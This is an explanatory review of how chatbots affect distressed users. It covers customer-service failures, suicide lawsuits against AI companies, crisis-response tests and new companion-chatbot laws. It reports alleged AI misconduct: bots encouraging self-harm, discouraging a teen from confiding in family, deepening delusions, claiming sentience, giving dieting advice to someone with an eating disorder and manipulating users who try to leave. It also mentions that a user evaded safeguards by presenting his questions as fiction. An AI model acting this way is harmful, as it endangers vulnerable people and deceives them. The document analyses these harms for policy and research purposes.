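Some customers report distress when digital or AI tools fail them. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults, 59% of whom were vulnerable by the financial regulator's definition, for instance because of illness, bereavement or low savings. Of the vulnerable group, 17% had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool did not work for them, compared with 5% of other adults. About a third of that 17%, or roughly 64 people, felt stressed, anxious or frustrated as a result. Because that number is small and the question covered digital tools in general, the survey can't show how much distress bots cause.

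The best evidence that a bot can calm someone in one conversation comes from outside customer service. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, asked 1,208 American employees to recall something at work that had made them angry and discuss it in at least five rounds of chat. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told about half that they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. The bot always encouraged people to see the event differently, for example by considering that a rude colleague might have problems at home. For some participants, it also validated their anger and claimed to share it. The table shows how far anger fell on a scale from 1 to 7.

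| Whom people thought they were talking to | New perspective only | New perspective and validation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| A human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Validation therefore helped a little, and so did believing that a person was listening. Li and Shih had no group that went without a chat, so some of the anger might have faded anyway. They also excluded 87 people who didn't believe Emily Carter was a person, which may have made the human label's effect look larger than it was.

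*Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports larger effects for replies to verbal harassment. People felt more heard (d = 0.82) and better able to cope (d = 1.15) after reading replies from language models than after reading ones from human experts. Neither experiment tested a bot belonging to a company that had caused the problem.

### How service differs from companionship

Customers may have no choice about using a service bot, whereas people choose a companion app and can delete it. Someone who loses a bank card at midnight, for example, has to use whatever channel the bank offers. That customer wants the conversation to end quickly, and the bank usually does too. Because service companies often save money when conversations are shorter, the likelier danger is that a bot closes the conversation too early or never passes it to a person. Companion bots may instead discourage users from leaving, because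 their companies benefit when users stay.

The company's interests can also conflict with the customer's. A man might tell a lender's bot that he is desperate and that his sister could lend him money. A debt collector could use this to decide how hard to press him, rather than to understand his situation as a counsellor would.

Many customers are also in distress before the chat begins, because people contact insurers after a diagnosis, airlines after a death and lenders after losing a job. *Supporting vulnerable customers*, by the British charity Money and Mental Health, reports that four in ten people with mental health problems find it difficult to resolve problems with essential services, compared with one in ten other people. One person described "panic attacks and less often suicidal ideation" from the stress of dealing with these services. These accounts cover human staff as well as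 bots.

### A crisis in a billing chat

Suppose Ruth, a recent widow, receives a final demand for £640 and opens her energy supplier's chat window at nine in the evening. She tells the billing bot that her husband used to deal with all this, that he died in March and that she can't see the point of carrying on.

First, the bot may not recognize that Ruth could be suicidal. She might mean that she sees no point in keeping the account, or no point in living. Software that searches for words such as "suicide" would miss the remark. A language model might detect it, but if its instructions cover only bills, it could still offer condolences and send her a form for changing the name on the account. It would be better to ask her directly whether she is thinking of ending her life.

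Even if the bot recognises the danger, the handover to a person can fail. The specialist team went home at six, so Ruth joins the general queue. Twenty minutes later, an adviser who can see her account number but not her message asks how he can help. She may not want to repeat to a stranger what she told the bot, and may ask for more time to pay instead.

Even a good conversation with the adviser can achieve nothing without follow-up. Unless he puts a hold on the debt, the billing system will send Ruth a disconnection warning later that week. If nobody records what she said, she will have to explain it all again next time.

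Because all three steps have to work, small failure rates add up. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all of them would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

More than a quarter of customers like Ruth would still go without proper help.

Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice*, describes a test of a bank's chatbot that went well. A mystery shopper for the charity Money and Mental Health told the bot that a mental health problem was affecting their spending. The bot recognised the disclosure and passed the shopper to a member of staff within about a minute. The shopper didn't want to use the phone, so the adviser transferred the chat to a specialist team, and nobody asked the shopper to repeat the story. The specialist discussed ways to limit spending, suggested sources of treatment and invited the shopper to come back.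 The test shows that a good handover is possible, but it doesn't show how common good handovers are. It was a single test, at a bank that had worked with the charity for years, and the shopper disclosed the problem openly. In the Payments Association survey, customers described getting stuck in loops with a bot and never reaching a person. Easier access to a person was the improvement that vulnerable customers most often asked for (39%).

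### Tessa and Air Canada

Two well-known failures involved older bots. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. They gave it only prewritten replies because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass said its contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it.

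In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, as the organization prepared to close its human helpline. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that this was within a week of NEDA announcing that Tessa would replace the helpline's staff. NEDA later described closing the helpline and offering Tessa as separate decisions.

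Generative AI may not have been the only problem. An expert had complained in October 2022 that Tessa was telling people to choose "healthy" snacks. Cass said this text was prewritten, but the original researchers denied writing it. Nobody has established how many people followed Tessa's advice or became more ill because of it. But the dispute shows that an organisation can test a bot carefully and still not know what it is telling users a year later.

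In the second case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares on the day his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the same message linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline.

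In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that Air Canada had negligently misled its customer and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had claimed only the difference in fares, so the tribunal did not consider whether the episode had made his grief worse. The airline never explained what kind of software it used. A modern language model might write a kinder message to a grieving customer, but it could make the same mistake if nobody gave it the correct policy.

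### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

Companies often give bots a name and a face to make them friendlier. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, found that this can backfire with angry customers. They analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's customers and a bot with a woman's name and a cartoon face. Customers who used angry words tended to rate the bot lower the more often they called it by its name. There was no such link among customers who showed no anger.

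The researchers then ran experiments in which people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. Participants used either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote as "I". One version of the story added delays and unhelpful phone calls to make people angry, and a separate experiment made them sad. The table gives average satisfaction out of five stars.

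| Customer's mood | Plain bot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Crolic and her co-authors argue that a human-like bot raises customers' expectations, and that angry customers react more harshly when it disappoints them. In line with this, the effect disappeared when the bot clearly solved the problem or when people expected less of it. But the experimental bots used menus and fixed text, so they were bound to disappoint anyone who expected a human-like conversation.

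### Do newer bots fare better?

Language models converse far better than Jamie could, but the problem remains. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, at least one of which used a live language model. Customers often found it intrusive when bots acknowledged and mirrored their negative feelings. They then thought the bot less competent and were less satisfied. Human staff can calm a customer with the same kind of empathy, according to the university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

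Other results are more favourable. *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) found in three experiments that empathy generally made customers more satisfied, though it could make them less satisfied when they were short of time. Kuanr and colleagues found that people reacted less badly to a failure by a human-like bot than by a plain one. This seems to contradict *Blame the Bot*, but Kuanr and colleagues didn't set out to make people angry before the chat, so both findings could be right.

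It may also matter whom the customer is angry with. The bot in Li and Shih's experiment claimed to share people's anger, much as the bots in Han's experiments did, but it calmed its users. They were angry about something at work that the bot had nothing to do with. When an airline has lost someone's luggage, "I share your frustration" comes from the airline's own software. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

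Customers may also judge a reply by what it offers them. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed 180 people real complaints about food deliveries, with replies from either the restaurants or a language model. Before learning who had written the replies, 66% were satisfied with the AI's apologies and 55% with the human ones. But the researchers had told the model to consider compensation. It readily offered refunds and free meals, which it would not have to pay for, while some of the restaurants had made excuses.

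The researchers then revealed who had written each reply. Ratings of the human replies changed significantly on four of eight measures, including apology, while ratings of the AI replies changed significantly on only one. These overall tests fit the conclusion that people rate an apology more highly when they know a person wrote it. That is milder than the warning in the paper's abstract that simulated empathy violates customers' trust once they learn its source.

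### A calmer customer or a less careful one?

There is a reasonable case for a sympathetic service bot. It can explain a bill repeatedly without sounding irritated, at any hour. Computer Weekly also reports an industry claim that people, especially younger ones, are more comfortable telling a chatbot about money worries than telling a person. If that is true, a bot could help a company discover sooner that a customer needs more time to pay.

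The same ease could also work against the customer. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (2026) cites research in which warm, human-like conversation made chatbots seem less risky and made people feel more connected to them. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 30 people tried service bots and found those that responded to emotion more trustworthy and competent, although they were no better at solving the problem. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because customers who trust a bot more than its help deserves may stop checking what it tells them.

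Calming people down isn't always in their interest either. Li and Shih note that anger can motivate people to confront unfair treatment. If a company has overcharged a man by £200 and its bot persuades him to see things from the company's side, he may end the chat in a better mood and never get his money back. The chat could still look like a success on measures of satisfaction, and even of distress.

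None of these studies shows customers losing money because a bot was kind to them. Han's experiments suggest that many would become more suspicious instead. Sad customers, who would include many of the bereaved, may be more at risk than angry ones, since sad customers liked Jamie better than the plain bot. A company could reduce the risk by having its bot state what the customer is entitled to before offering sympathy.

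### What carries over from companions

The short-term relief of feeling heard probably carries over to customer service bots, at least when the bot also solves the problem. The extra mistakes that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models probably carry over too. If a grieving passenger wrongly assumes that she can claim a discount after her flight, a warm bot may be more likely to agree with her, which could cost her hundreds of pounds. There is also a danger that people will confide in a service bot instead of someone who could act, even though some laws on companion chatbots exempt service bots.

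The findings on loneliness, separation distress and social displacement are much less relevant to customer service bots. Few people talk to their bank's bot for company, and a short chat about a direct debit doesn't replace time with friends. Someone in long-term debt might contact the same bot every week and come to rely on it, but none of the service studies followed customers for long enough to find out whether this happens.

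Most service companies want short chats, so they have little reason to put emotional pressure on a customer who is saying goodbye. But when a customer tries to cancel a subscription, the company has the same reason as a companion app to keep the person talking, and could use the same tactics.

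## Can suicide and other severe harm be traced to a bot?

Tests show that bots sometimes give dangerous replies to people in crisis, and some families have chat records suggesting that such replies contributed to a death. But no reported court decision has yet held a chatbot company liable for such a death, and nobody knows whether bots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

### Replies, causes and rates

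News coverage tends to merge three questions: whether a bot gave dangerous replies, whether those replies contributed to someone's death or injury, and how often this happens among all users.

A chat log can show whether the bot's replies were dangerous if it is complete. But lawyers choose the excerpts that appear in a lawsuit, and they may leave out, for example, fifty messages in which the bot urged the user to call a crisis line.

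It is harder to show that a reply contributed to a death than that it was dangerous. Suppose a man tells a bot on Monday that he plans to end his life, and it answers only that he sounds tired. On Wednesday he loses his job, and on Friday he dies. The reply was dangerous because it missed a chance to get him help, but an investigator can't tell from the log whether a better one would have kept him alive. The investigator would also need his medical history and accounts from people who saw him that week. Logs are most useful when someone was wavering, for instance about to tell a relative, and the bot argued against doing so. A bot might also contribute without any shocking reply, if its sympathy led someone to stop confiding in other people.

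To find out how often a bot contributes to suicide or other severe harm, researchers would have to count all users, including those who weren't harmed, and compare them with similar people who didn't use the bot.

Courts deal only with the case in front of them. In an American civil case, the family generally has to show that the product was probably a substantial cause of the death, but not that it was the only cause. With some exceptions, American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that relieves others of legal responsibility, so companies are likely to contest causation at any trial.

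### Character.AI: settlements and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that it urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. The company argued, among other things, that the law protects a chatbot's output as free speech.

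In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how the bot had affected Setzer.

A trial might have examined whether the bots caused the deaths, but in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several families' cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, so the settlements are not evidence either way.

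Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging unfair, false, misleading or deceptive acts, according to two psychiatrists writing in *Psychiatric Times* (Frances and Pierre, 2026). Such a case may be easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because a state can argue that a company misled parents about safety without having to show that a bot caused any particular suicide.

Character.AI has entered bankruptcy, though its app is still running. The company filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets an American business keep operating under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

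Character.AI has chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer for its app and values the bid at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs a judge's approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have objected to the terms for handing over users' chat histories. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

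Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually continue consumer protection cases. A trial over what Character.AI's bots told children looks less likely now that several families have settled their claims and the business is up for sale.

### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more cases. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to help with a farewell note and discouraged him from letting his family see how desperate he was. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in.

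OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company argues that Raine had thought about suicide for years, consulted other sources, including a suicide forum, and got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying his questions were for a fictional character. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

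Both accounts could be accurate, since a bot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer the next time. The allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family notice is especially relevant to causation, because somebody might have intervened at that moment. But OpenAI's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts makes it harder to know what would have happened without the bot.

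In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that one court handle 13 such cases together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o, the model that many users campaigned to keep. The cases are still at an early stage. In August the court was approving a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

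Some allegations involve violence against others. One federal lawsuit claims that ChatGPT contributed to a man's decision to kill his mother and then himself. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

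Thirteen more complaints were filed in two days in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced some of the private suits filed that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

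### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide about two months later. His father sued Google in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini drew Gavalas into a series of delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, the Associated Press reports (O'Brien, 2026).

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. If both sides are right, those reminders did not end his delusion. The full log would show whether Gemini returned to the story afterward, which would matter more than the number of reminders.

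It is particularly hard to tell whether a bot caused a delusion, because developing psychosis may itself lead someone to talk to a bot all night. The bot could still make the delusion worse by agreeing that the user is on a secret mission, whereas a friend might become alarmed and call a doctor. To separate the bot's effect from the illness's, a psychiatrist would want to know whether the delusion came before the heavy use, and whether its content first appeared in the user's messages or the bot's.

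By early December 2026, no finding of liability had been reported in any of these cases, and *Emma v. Google*, the case about a school computer, had begun only in November. Courts may be open to such claims, though. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent social media companies liable for harm to young users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chatbot cases differ because the company's own model generates the words, which makes it harder to blame another user but also raises the unsettled question of whether those words count as speech.

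### How bots respond to simulated crises

To find out how bots usually respond, researchers write messages from an imaginary person in crisis and grade the replies.

Ryan Brewster and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* (2025), posed as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or a drug problem and wrote to 25 chatbots. In *Psychiatric Services* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, asked three general assistants 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question could be. Pichowicz and colleagues, in *Scientific Reports* (2025), sent 29 chatbot apps a series of messages written as if by someone whose risk of suicide was rising. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave two OpenAI models 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. OpenAI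 ran its own test in October 2025 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | An inappropriate response | Companions 78%, general assistants 17% |
| McBain and colleagues | A direct answer to a high-risk question | ChatGPT 78%, Claude 69%, Gemini 20% |
| Pichowicz and colleagues | An inadequate response | 48% of apps |
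| Center for Counting Digital Hate | A harmful response | GPT-5 53%, GPT-4o 43% |
| OpenAI | A response that broke its own guidelines | Original GPT-5 23%, October update 9% |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. In McBain's test, none of the assistants directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. Gemini scored low, but it also often refused to answer harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. In the study by Pichowicz and colleagues, another 52% of the apps gave only marginal responses and none met the full standard. The apps commonly gave an emergency number for the wrong country.

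Brewster and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested companions and general assistants with the same scenarios. Companions referred the teenager to a source of help in only 11% of conversations, compared with 73% for general assistants. A companion's instructions may explain part of the gap, since breaking off to recommend a hotline would conflict with an instruction to stay in character as a boyfriend. But they tested each bot on only three scenarios, so the results are weak evidence about any individual app.

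Results like these go out of date quickly. McBain and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the companies that made them have since replaced all three. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and replaced both versions of GPT-5. The older results still matter for the lawsuits because many plaintiffs used GPT-4o.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in the campaign group's test, although OpenAI objected that the group had tested the models without the extra protections in ChatGPT. In a *Nature Medicine* study (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the product for medical questions, with 60 invented cases in varying circumstances. It displayed its crisis message unpredictably, and more often when a suicidal patient mentioned no specific method than when they did, even though a specific plan usually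 means greater danger.

Most of these tests also involve short conversations, while the lawsuits describe weeks or months of chat. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and bots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Since everyone in the study had reported harm, these figures don't show how common such conversations are.

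### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The company used software to look for signs of distress in conversations.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
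| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

If the share stayed at 0.15%, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. Even so small a share can mean more people than any national crisis service could easily handle.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. With shares this small, even slight errors matter. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%, while missed cases would lower the estimate. The estimates also don't include people in crisis who never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

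OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its test, so the 9% failure rate doesn't imply that about 100,000 of the 1.2 million people got a bad response each week. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, though it could also be higher in very long conversations.

OpenAI's estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because a figure of this size could arise even if the bot had no effect. In a government survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. If the planning lasted five or six weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would be doing it in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough, since the duration was chosen to produce that match and ChatGPT's users live all over the world.

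### Why counting cases can't settle it

The same problem affects deaths. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, and the bot had no effect at all, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is nearly 200 a day. The true number would depend on users' ages and countries, but it would certainly be large. Nearly all of these people would have used ChatGPT within a week or so of their deaths, simply because they were weekly users. Some would have told it how they felt. So journalists could find many deaths that followed conversations with a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless.

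Frances and Pierre count at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025, involving seven people who died by suicide. That this is a tiny number next to the 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT users doesn't show that the bots are safe, because most families never sue and many never see the chat log. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. Either change would be almost impossible to notice in national statistics, and nobody could identify the people ChatGPT had saved.

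A trial could detect such effects in principle, but it would have to be enormous. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicide deaths, researchers would need to follow more than 35 million people for a year. For a change of 1%, they would need billions. They could study suicide attempts or thoughts instead, which are much more common, but a change in thoughts doesn't necessarily mean a matching change in deaths.

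Psychiatric researchers in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots might have had harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. The true number may well be higher, because the search could find only cases where a doctor had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. But the doctors' notes can't establish that a bot caused a patient's decline. The proportion also doesn't apply to users in general, because these patients were already receiving psychiatric care.

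Base rates don't weaken the evidence in an individual case. If a log shows a bot talking a frightened teenager out of telling his mother, the log is still evidence about his death, even though thousands of other users would have died anyway. Base rates show only that tracing a death to a bot requires evidence from the content of the chat, beyond the fact that the death followed it.

### Users who say a bot saved them

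In a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford, published in *npj Mental Health Research* (2024), 30 students credited the chatbot Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. One participant said that Replika had almost certainly been the sole reason they hadn't taken their own life on at least one occasion.

These accounts have the same problem as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened without the bot. Most suicidal crises pass without an attempt. In the American survey, about 12.8 million adults had seriously thought about suicide during 2023, and about 1.5 million had attempted it. Someone who talks to Replika through a terrible night and feels better in the morning might have survived without the bot, though it may still have helped.

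All the participants had used Replika for at least a month, so the survey missed anyone who had tried it in a crisis and quit sooner, or who had died. But some participants may have believed that Replika had saved them and not said so, because the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

The survey took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when Replika combined an early language model with scripted replies. Its results therefore can't show how a current companion would respond to someone in the same situation. They are still a reason not to judge these bots by lawsuits alone, because people who get through a crisis with a bot's help have no reason to sue.

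## What do the rules require, and do the safeguards work?

Since 2025, England, California, New York and China have adopted rules for bots that users might become attached to. Companion apps are now subject to legal requirements, school software is covered by detailed but non-binding guidance, and customer service bots are largely exempt. Lawmakers often choose reminders and time limits, but there is little evidence that either protects users. There is better evidence for making models less flattering and less likely to build a bond with users.

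### England's standards for school software

England's rules are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), guidance mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

Under these standards, an AI tutor should sound like software, using phrases such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" and avoiding "I think". It should have no name, avatar or character that suggests a person, and it should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings or try to form a relationship with them. The standards make an exception for role-play with a clear teaching purpose. For example, a French tutor could play a waiter, as long as the exercise has a time limit and the screen makes clear that it is role-play.

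Under the standards, products should also suggest breaks and set a hard time limit. Once a pupil reaches it, the software ends the session and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record why. The software should keep what a pupil types only if this supports learning or is needed for monitoring. It should not flatter pupils, for instance by calling an idea brilliant and urging them to act on it.

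A tutor should not ask about feelings, but it should detect signs of distress. These include mentions of self-harm or mental illness, phrases such as "no one will help", a sudden rise in requests for help and spikes in night-time use. Depending on the case, the software should direct the pupil to support or alert the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Suppliers should keep that person's contact details up to date so that alerts reach them. Emma's lawyers say the alert about her did not.

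Replies to a distressed pupil should be supportive but "non-validating and non-pathologising", and should always direct the pupil to human help. If a girl types that everyone would be better off without her, the tutor should neither agree nor tell her she has depression. It could say that this sounds very hard and ask which adult she could speak to today. A developer who took "non-validating" to mean "unsympathetic" could make things worse, since much of the comfort people get seems to come from feeling heard.

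Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, describes the standards as non-statutory. A company therefore doesn't break the law just by giving its tutor a name, though a school can refuse to buy the product. Some related duties are legally binding under data protection law, which covers pupils' personal information, and the Online Safety Act, which covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content with one another.

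Compliance is probably patchy. When the standards came out, Davies suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined scenarios and product concepts that illustrate the standards, because developers and schools still need to work out what the standards mean in practice.

Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, explained the rule against human-like design in the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, arguing that AI that mimics people's social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The survey of students in Fujian fits this view, but it can't show that removing an avatar would prevent attachment. On-screen characters also seem to help pupils learn a little. Giving up that benefit is a reasonable precaution for a tutor that a child uses alone every evening, but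 harder to justify for a cartoon guide in a ten-minute fractions exercise.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's law, known as SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. The text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its main requirements are:

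- If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI.
- The operator must have a protocol for preventing the bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the bot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.
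- From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it has made.

Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. With the fixed sum, a family doesn't have to put a dollar value on its suffering, but it still has to show that the violation caused the injury, which is hard in cases of suicide. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations. If each missed reminder counted separately, a year of nightly three-hour chats could lead to $365,000 in damages.

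Heavy users may never see the break reminder. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it but never reaches the three continuous hours that trigger the reminder. The duties to minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company may have fewer obligations if it doesn't ask. SB 243 also doesn't prohibit companions from flattering users, encouraging attachment or pleading with users who try to leave.

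The annual reports will show how often bots refer people to a crisis service, but not whether the referrals made anyone safer. A high number could mean that an app has many users in crisis, that its software detects them reliably, or that it sends a hotline number to many users who aren't in crisis.

California has since added to these rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of bills that includes limits on children's chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children and let families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026).

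### Stricter rules in New York and China

New York's law bans unsafe design features for minors instead of relying on warnings. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists 12 categories of these features, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies may not design chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or have lewd conversations with children. They must also check users' ages, offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification, and delete the age data afterwards.

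China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers may not induce emotional dependence, cater excessively to users or damage their real relationships. Minors may not have a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Parents must be able to see a summary of their child's use and block particular characters.

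Chinese providers must also collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly call the guardian or contact. This goes much further than California's crisis referral, and it could save someone who would never phone a hotline. It could also expose a user to a relative they had complained about, if that relative is the listed contact.

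When a user asks to leave, a Chinese service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule covers the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas found on companion apps. It is easy to enforce, because an inspector could say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the manipulative replies. Proving that an app had induced dependence would be much harder, because dependence may take months to develop and is partly due to the user.

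Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) in cases that endanger life and health, a small sum for a large company, though the authorities can also order a service to close. Some of the rules do not concern users' wellbeing, such as the ban on content that undermines national unity. But Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Chen Liang expects the measures to move companies away from maximising engagement.

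| Rules | Main exclusions | Response to long use | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's school standards | Products not offered for use in education | Breaks, then a hard limit that staff control | No penalty under the standards themselves |
| California's SB 243 | Bots used only for customer service, business operations or technical help; some game bots and voice assistants | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Private lawsuits |
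| China's measures | Customer service, education, work assistants and factual questions, if there is no continuing emotional interaction | Reminder every two hours for users who show signs of dependence | Warnings, fines or closure |

### Why customers get less protection

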